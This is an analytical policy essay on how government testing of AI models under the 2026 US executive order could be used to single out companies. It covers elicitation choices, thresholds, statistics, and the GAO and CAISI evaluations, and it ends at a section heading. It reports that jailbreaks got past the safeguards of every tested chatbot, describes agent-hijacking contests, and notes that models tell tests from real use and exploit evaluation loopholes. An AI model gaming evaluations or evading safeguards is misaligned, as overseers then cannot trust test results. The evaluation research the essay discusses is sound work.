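# Preventing government misuse of AI model testing against particular companies

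## Government testing of AI models and what misuse would mean

Several governments now test advanced AI models, often before their public release, to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, officials also have the legal power to take a model off the market or shut its maker out of government work. Combined with test results, these powers can help keep dangerous models out of use, but an official could also use them to hurt a company he dislikes or help one he favours. The possibility of such misuse became a political issue in June 2026, when President Trump set up a national testing scheme by executive order and, ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted the two strongest models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

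### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare models on the same work. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem with the US government's testing centre. It is meant to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

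Other evaluations look less like exams. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, distinguishes automated benchmarks from red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, and from agentic evaluations, in which a model works through long tasks with tools. The British government's test of Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first shared only with selected organisations, was closer to an agentic evaluation. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours.

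A score reflects the testers' effort as well as the model. That effort, called elicitation, consists of the tools, prompts and repeated attempts that draw out a model's best performance. Testers may also work with a version that customers never see. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the testing centre, explains in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give the US government models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Officials want to know what a model could do if someone got past the protections. A threshold is the score or capability at which a model becomes subject to special treatment. A threshold of 60% means little until someone specifies how many attempts the model gets. In January 2026, NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated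 Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

Governments test AI models because they would otherwise depend on the developers' word. Ball and Frazier write that the leading laboratories understand what their models can do weeks or months before hospitals, banks and local governments get a chance to prepare, and that this gap is widening. The House Republican Policy Committee likewise justifies the 2026 order as a way to get an "early look" at powerful models. Testing has also changed what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

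Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities grow fast and evidence of harm arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the same report, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model can pass a test despite having a dangerous capability.

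### Testing, licensing and enforcement

Testing gives a government information about a model. Licensing requires a company to get official permission before it releases a product. Enforcement is the use of legal power against a particular company, such as ordering it to withdraw a model. A government can do any of these without the others. For example, it can test every model without restricting any of them, and it can restrict a model it has never tested.

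Ball and Frazier reviewed the US statutes that a president might use to compel developers to submit models for vetting, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, and found no clear basis in any of them. They recommended voluntary testing instead, partly because developers have their own reasons to agree, such as not wanting to be the company that skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks.

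But a voluntary test can become a licence requirement in practice, which is usually called de facto licensing. A developer that expects trouble for releasing a model without government approval will wait for approval, even if no law requires it. A few weeks before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions that may have nothing to do with safety. Ordinary licensing can be abused in the same way, but it usually comes with protections. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points to drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials work with some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can later review. A company under de facto licensing may bear the burden of a licence without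 any of these protections.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Federal testing of frontier models began under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, housed in NIST, which announced its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the companies would get feedback on possible safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include other frontier developers.

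Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He explained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The work changed less than the name. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also took on assessments of foreign AI systems.

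By 5 May 2026, when NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. So every major American developer was taking part, although no statute required it or made the centre permanent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, bills to put CAISI into law had made no progress.

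In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the job. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) reported that some officials believed the administration's feud with Anthropic was behind his removal. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new executive order into effect. By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in November *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office.

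### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after cancelling an earlier signing. The draft had given the government 90 days with a new model. Industry figures objected, including the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the period was cut to "up to" 30 days, which Sacks called a game changer because laboratories could comply without delaying releases.

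Most of the order deals with defending government computer systems. Section 3 is the part that matters to developers. It puts three officials in charge: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). They had 60 days to act. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has only a consulting role.

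Under section 3(a), these officials must build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold past which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for, do not affect the designation. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. On a narrow reading, the wording might let the director choose only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, and Hickok also reads it as letting the director decide individual cases. Developers may see the assessments "as appropriate", but they are not guaranteed access.

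Keeping the benchmark secret stops adversaries from using it to work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok, a critic of the order, acknowledges. But it also means that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed this out to its clients, along with the lack of the public comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting.

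Section 3(b) covers the voluntary framework, which the officials must design with AI developers. Through it a developer may do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections;
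3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

The 30 days cover the period before a model's release to the trusted partners, and the order sets no date by which the public must get it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model inside a favoured circle indefinitely. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one, although early access to the strongest models could be worth a great deal to a bank or a security company whose competitors lack it. It also has no rule for resolving disagreements. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what happens if the 30 days run out before testing is finished, or while the testers and the developer still disagree over a fix. On paper,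 the developer can release the model in either case.

Nothing in section 3 compels a company to hand over an unreleased model. The benchmarks, however, are not voluntary, since the instruction to build them does not depend on any company's consent. Breaking Defense (2026) was therefore right about the benchmarks when it reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. An agency with power over exports could therefore use it against a model that the NSA had flagged, despite section 3(c).

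Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right or benefit, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. Such clauses are routine in executive orders. Under this one, a developer cannot sue merely because officials, for example, kept a model for 40 days or applied the threshold to one company and not another. The suit would need another legal basis, such as the Constitution or a statute.

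The officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In June, the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation had called the scheme a de facto licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress did the same in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Four explanations for one restriction

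When the order was issued, CyberScoop quoted two people who were concerned about abuse. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to use testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan ends. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the voluntary approach but warned against using it to punish companies "for political or other arbitrary reasons".

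The feared misuse is targeted enforcement, the use of a general power against one company for reasons unrelated to the power's purpose, such as the company's speech or its rivalry with a favoured firm. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from unequal treatment that has other causes. For example, officials might make a company hold back a model because testers found that it can break into corporate networks unaided, while a rival's model goes on sale the same week.

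The restriction may be justified. The finding may be sound, and the burden may fall on one company because it was the first to develop a capability that its rival's model still lacks. This will happen often at the frontier. Sacks wrote that the order was meant for models representing "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", with Mythos as his example, and a rule like that will tend to apply to one developer at a time.

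Testers can also produce an unfair outcome by honest error, even when they follow a sound procedure. They might misread a result, or a rival company's model might behave more safely in testing than it does in use.

Inconsistent treatment is a separate problem, in which officials let through a rival's equally capable model, perhaps because nobody tested it or because another office applied a different standard. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the administration's conduct in June 2026 as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Even officials with no grudge against any company would treat companies unequally under such a system.

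Retaliation and favouritism depend on motive. Officials retaliate when they restrict a company's model because of something the company said or refused to do, and they show favouritism when they spare a rival because of who owns it. They can also show favouritism without restricting any model, by being generous when they choose trusted partners.

Error, inconsistency and deliberate misuse need different remedies. A second test can correct an error, and written criteria make inconsistency easier to avoid and to spot. Neither is much use against an official with a grudge, who can decide which company to test first and how closely to examine its model. Officials may also have mixed motives, as when a model is dangerous and they dislike the company that made it. It is then useful to ask whether they would have done the same to a company they had no quarrel with.

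### Evidence that would tell them apart

The best evidence of whether officials are singling out a company is probably how they treat other companies' models of similar capability. When the government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026, observers asked whether it had singled the company out. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, answered by noting that within two weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. That counts against the idea that officials were interested only in Anthropic, but it does not explain why they began with Anthropic or show whether they treated both companies equally harshly.

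A threshold set before anyone tested the model and a written finding that predates the restriction are hard to fake. Reasons first given after a company complains or a court asks for them deserve less trust, although in a real emergency officials may justifiably act before writing down their reasons.

Officials' statements can be the most direct evidence of motive, but they are easy to overread. Hickok quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's boast that his department had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever". The boast is good evidence of hostility at the Pentagon, but weaker evidence about the Commerce Department, which imposed the June restriction, unless something connects the two decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the suspicion that the restriction continued the feud, and the Brennan Center noted that allies of the administration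 denied it, but neither claim proves the motive.

Another possible sign of misuse is a mismatch between the restriction and the danger. If testers find a flaw in a model's safeguards, one would expect the restriction to end when the company repairs the flaw. If it ends instead when the company drops a lawsuit or rewrites its terms of service, that suggests the restriction had another purpose.

Outsiders can gather little of this evidence when the benchmark is classified. Hickok complains that researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot learn what the threshold is or how consistently officials apply it. The secrecy also makes it hard for an administration that has acted fairly to show that it has.

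### The danger of a state that cannot act

Constraints on officials can also weaken oversight, and some critics worry far more about weakness than about abuse. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong." The Congressional Research Service lists ways the voluntary scheme could prove too weak: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The Brennan Center criticizes the administration but still wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or halt a release. Anthropic itself has argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

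Companies also have a strong incentive to claim persecution. A delay of a few weeks can cost a developer a lot of revenue, and an accusation of political bias is easy to make. If a quarrel with the government were enough to discredit a restriction, a developer could protect a dangerous model by starting one. Developers on good terms with officials are also tempted to praise a discretionary system because they expect to benefit from it.

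A government can test AI models and still protect liberty. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concedes that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and someone who answers for the outcome, from a "reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships. Officials bound by a governance process could still stop a dangerous model, but they would have to show that it was dangerous by a standard written before they knew whose model it was.

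## How choices in testing can single out a company

A standard written in advance settles only part of a test. Testers still decide which models to examine, which tasks to set, how hard to test each model, what to compare it with, what counts as a failure and which results to publish. An official could bias any of these decisions against one company and still report every score accurately. Few of these decisions have a single right answer, so a biased choice can look like a reasonable one. Executive Order 14409 leaves nearly all of them open. Its text in the Federal Register has no rule on how many attempts a model gets, which other models testers must compare it with or whose model they examine first.

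### Which model, and how often

An official who wants a finding against a company can test its models more often than anyone else's. Suppose the company's models are harmless, but each test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging one. If officials run one test, the company has a 10% chance of an adverse finding. If they run five, its chance of passing them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one adverse finding. This assumes that false alarms occur independently and that a single bad result is enough for officials to act. Similar tests tend to go wrong together, which lowers the 41% figure. It would fall to 10% if all five tests always gave the same result.

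Officials can have innocent reasons for testing one company more than others. It may release more models, or its models may be more useful to study. CAISI used only one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an early study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. That model had ranked among the best at resisting such attacks in earlier tests. A study like this puts only Anthropic's failures on record, although its competitors' models might have done worse.

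Companies that give testers more access also expose more of their flaws. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its Claude models at different stages of development, and to one of its safeguard systems, and that the researchers found several ways past Claude's protections. A company that had offered less access would probably have fewer known flaws, so an official who judged companies by that number would penalise the more open ones.

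Favouritism can enter when officials decide which models to judge together. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, was approving "families" of models rather than single ones, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The agency planned to assess Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, as a pair. Approving models by family saves work, but officials could approve a riskier new model partly because an older one is safe. House Democrats wrote to the agency that they were concerned its work with Grok would boost Musk's businesses, though their concern is not evidence that anyone skewed a test.

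### Which tasks

Two sets of results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show how much a verdict on a model can depend on the tasks. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published hacking results that put K3 well behind the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while those models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

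Both sets of results can be right. Moonshot had an incentive to publish tests on which its model did well, and the governments wanted to know about hacking. But an official who could choose tasks after seeing early scores could make the same model seem close to the frontier or far from it. A hacking test could also consist mostly of the kind of software flaw that one company's model happens to be good at finding.

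### How hard the testers try

How testers elicit a model's abilities can affect its score as much as the abilities themselves. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, attempts are independent, and testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The expected share of tasks solved after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50, and first exceeds 50% at 14. If the threshold were 50%, two equally capable models would fall on opposite sides of it if testers gave one 10 attempts per task and the other 50.

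Real tasks differ in difficulty, which weakens the effect. The last column below shows the case where the model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, which keeps its average at 5%.

| Attempts per task | Solved if every task has a 5% chance | Solved if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% |
| 50 | 92% | just under 50% |

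In the second case, the model scores about 17 points higher with 50 attempts than with 10, but still falls just below the threshold.

Testers treat a company unfairly if they make 50 attempts to attack its model and only 10 to attack another company's. Making 50 attempts is not unfair in itself, and stopping at 10 may understate the danger, because a criminal who can tell when an attack has worked and has the means to keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed.

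Smaller choices about how a test is run can also change a model's score. In its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for answers in a set format. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the capability tests in the same assessment, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. If a company declined to supply such a version, its model would refuse more tasks and could score as less dangerous.

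### What to compare it with, and where to draw the line

Testing one model alone cannot show whether it adds to the danger people already face. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders made this argument after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, writing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An official who wants a model to look alarming can leave out comparisons with other models or compare it with an old, weak one.

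Officials can also single out a company by setting the threshold after seeing the scores, because they can then put it between a company they like and one they don't. Short tests make this easier because luck alone can produce large gaps between scores. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 tasks drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, about 22 points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 28% and 72%. If two models could each solve half the pool, and testers gave each a different random set of 20 tasks, their scores would differ by at least 20 points about 27% of the time.

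Repeated runs of a single long task have the same problem. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of 10 attempts, and the two most capable models that UK AISI and CAISI mention did so in six and seven. One success in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. A rule restricting any model that has completed the attack at least once would cover all three, while a rule restricting models that complete it more than half the time would exclude K3. Either rule is defensible, so an official who already knew the results could choose between them based on whether they wanted to restrict K3.

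### What counts as a failure

Testers have particular latitude when they assess safeguards, because nobody has built one that always works. CAISI helped to analyse a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, likewise concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. If one successful attack is enough to fail a model, officials can fail any company by testing its model for long enough.

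Testers must also decide how bad an answer has to be to count against a model. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, and kept whichever worked best on each model. It then measured how often the model complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained. On malicious hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A tester who recorded only whether the model answered would have missed this.

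Finally, officials choose what to publish. They could release one company's worst result next to another's average, or publish one bad result and withhold four good ones. In July 2026, weeks after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, it released assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both assessments include American models only as a standard of comparison.

### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

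The GAO had to make many of these choices when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked for the investigation. According to MeriTalk (2026), investigators selected the four platforms using survey and web-traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid, and tested each platform once.

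All four platforms resisted at some point, for instance by refusing requests, but investigators got past the safeguards every time and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and doing their own research, they judged the resulting plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that matched no scheduled event.

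How bad a company's results look depends partly on how they are graded. One company went through more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with the GAO and pointed out that a third had produced harmless answers and another third refusals, while in other cases the model had redirected the user towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of the GAO replied that investigators had still got "the nefarious information that we were after", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The company was counting how often its safeguards worked, while Walsh was asking whether a determined person could beat them. Walsh's test seems more important for a terrorist attack, but every company is likely to fail it.

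Anthropic objected that the platforms had faced different scenarios and that the GAO, with no baseline without AI, could not measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation. According to MeriTalk, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the results reflected the chatbots only as they were that spring, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results could not be used to compare the platforms.

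The GAO's report, published in November 2026, did not identify which chatbot had produced which plan. If an official with the same four results had named only a company whose chatbot helped plan the bombing, the statement would have been accurate, but readers could not have known that two of the company's rivals had never been tested on that scenario. The random assignment did at least prevent investigators from giving the worse scenario to a company they disliked.

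However, anonymity and secrecy made the results harder to check. The GAO withheld the prompts to prevent copying, and Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the findings, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals, but this does not show whether the GAO was right about the older model.

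### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models give the public a much fuller view of how the US government compares AI developers. The first grew out of a political instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate leading models from China. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

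The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek did. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates".

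The presentation annoyed some open-source developers. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025), who makes uncensored models, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He complained that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, so readers could not tell whether DeepSeek's safeguards were unusually weak or typical of open models. He also objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, and that CAISI had tested for Chinese political bias but not American. He accused CAISI of conflating the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China with the risk of running a downloaded model at home.

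Hartford's complaint about comparisons has merit, although he overstates it, since gpt-oss is an open model. One such model gives little basis for separating the effect of openness from the effect of coming from China. His point about servers is a weaker criticism of the tests themselves, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models locally, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted. The jailbreak results therefore concern the models people download. Senator Budd's office defended the work in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), crediting it with helping developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. That may well be true, but it does not answer the complaint about which models CAISI chose for comparison.

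CAISI's two cost comparisons illustrate how much the choice of reference model matters. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. For its comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. An agency determined to make DeepSeek look bad would probably not have published that result.

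The V4 evaluation was more controversial for its overall ranking, which put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then converts the abilities into chess-style ratings. V4 got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1260, each give or take 28. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's.

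That rating depends on the weights. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and then weighted the benchmarks equally within each area. Abstract reasoning had one benchmark in the V4 results and mathematics had three, so the single abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4 scored 46% on abstract reasoning, against 79% for GPT-5.5, but scored 96% or 97% on every mathematics test, nearly matching the best American model. Weighting all benchmarks equally would also have been reasonable, and would probably have narrowed the gap. In response to suspicions of cherry-picking, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

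The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspected a political agenda and objected that CAISI showed a widening gap where independent measurements showed a roughly constant one. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that average, so the dispute is mostly about the trend. However, a separate Epoch AI comparison finds that the best open-weight models, which, like V4, anyone can download, have been only four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

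A summary can also give a slanted account of accurate results. In December 2025 CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and the DeepSeek model 36.7%. Kimi also beat all three American comparison models on one of the two mathematics tests. Its political censorship results depended heavily on language, with its answers agreeing with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI published both figures, so readers could see that neither describes the model by itself.

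By 2026 CAISI's reports had improved in some respects. The GLM-5.2 assessment listed Z.ai's claims alongside CAISI's results and reported that the model resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. But its main table of capability scores still compared open Chinese models with closed American ones, so Hartford's question about openness remained unanswered.

### Technical remedies and their limits

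Testers can register a protocol in advance by writing down the models, tasks, number of attempts and grading rules, and storing the document where nobody can alter it unnoticed. CAISI's commitment to its benchmarks was a partial version of this. Drug regulation goes further. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how scientists and statisticians from outside the company routinely help to design, pre-register and analyse drug trials. It also explains why the practice may transfer poorly to AI. Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as damage to the liver, whereas the possible harms from advanced AI are much less well defined. A rigid protocol might keep testers from pursuing an alarming behaviour that nobody had foreseen, unless they could label the result exploratory and confirm it in a fresh test. Registration also offers little protection against an official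 who writes the protocol with one company's weaknesses in mind.

Equal elicitation budgets address the example of 10 and 50 attempts. For V4, CAISI controlled the token budgets and the software through which models used tools, with a budget of a million weighted tokens on its main hacking benchmark. This approach takes computing time, and it can understate the danger of a model that needs special tools to show what it can do. Identical software may also suit one model better than another. Moonshot avoided that problem in one of its comparisons by running K3 in its own Kimi Code software and taking other models' best scores from several set-ups, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Letting developers choose their own set-up works when they want high scores, but if a high score brings a restriction, they have a reason to choose a bad set-up.

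Testing models already on the market alongside a new one would show whether the new one makes attackers more capable. But it multiplies the work, and testers need similar access to every model for the comparison to be fair. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, officials who look only at the added danger may never act. Someone also has to choose the comparison models, and a written filter like the one CAISI used for costs would leave less room to choose them to get a particular result.

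Blind scoring, in which graders do not know whose model produced an answer, is probably the cheapest remedy. It would help wherever grading takes judgement, such as when experts decide whether an attack plan is viable. Graders may still recognise a chatbot from its style, and whoever runs the model has to know which one it is. Blinding adds little when a computer checks whether an exploit worked, and it does not correct a biased choice of tasks.

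Published uncertainty ranges would discourage officials from treating 48% and 52% as different. Halving the margin of uncertainty takes four times as many tasks, so cutting it from 22 points to about 5 would require 400 tasks instead of 20. Testers could instead acknowledge a wide range, as UK AISI and CAISI did for K3, whose overall hacking score was based on one benchmark of 41 tasks. Officials would still have to decide what to do about a model whose range includes the threshold. If they act only when the whole range is above the threshold, they will let some dangerous models through.

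An uncertainty range also covers only the sources of error included in it. On 8 July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points, on that same 41-task benchmark. The joint British and American assessment published on 23 July gave it 24%. The difference is well outside the margin and may come from details of the test set-up.

Replication by a second team can catch such differences. In the earlier example, each test had a 10% false-alarm rate. If a second, independent team must confirm any adverse finding, that rate drops to 1%, and five tests of a harmless company's models produce at least one confirmed false alarm about 5% of the time instead of 41%. However, dangerous models also become more likely to pass, because two teams that each recognise such a model 80% of the time will both recognise it only 64% of the time. A second round also uses up part of a review period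 that may last only 30 days, and it gives more people access to an unreleased model. Replication will not correct a slanted protocol if both teams follow it.

These techniques do little to limit officials' choice of whom to test. Limiting it would require a rule that triggers the same tests for every model of similar capability, whoever made it, and a complete log of the tests officials ran, including those that found nothing. Anyone reviewing a restriction could then check whether the adverse finding came from the only test of that company or from the fifth.

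## The 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government had published no such log in June 2026, when it used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time it had done so. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic after another company reported a problem with Anthropic's newest model. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar ability, so the government's treatment of the two companies can be compared.

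### From Mythos to Fable 5

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos and said it would share the model only with selected technology and security firms, which could use it to find flaws in their own software. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the announcement led to a series of meetings between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior White House officials. The meetings, which both sides called productive, contributed to the executive order of 2 June.

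According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June after learning that an overseas organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without being threatened.

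On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The general public got Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch.

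People close to Anthropic differ on whether officials approved the release. One told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Others said only that officials knew about the launch and did not object. By either account, officials had a chance to raise concerns before the launch.

### The order of 12 June

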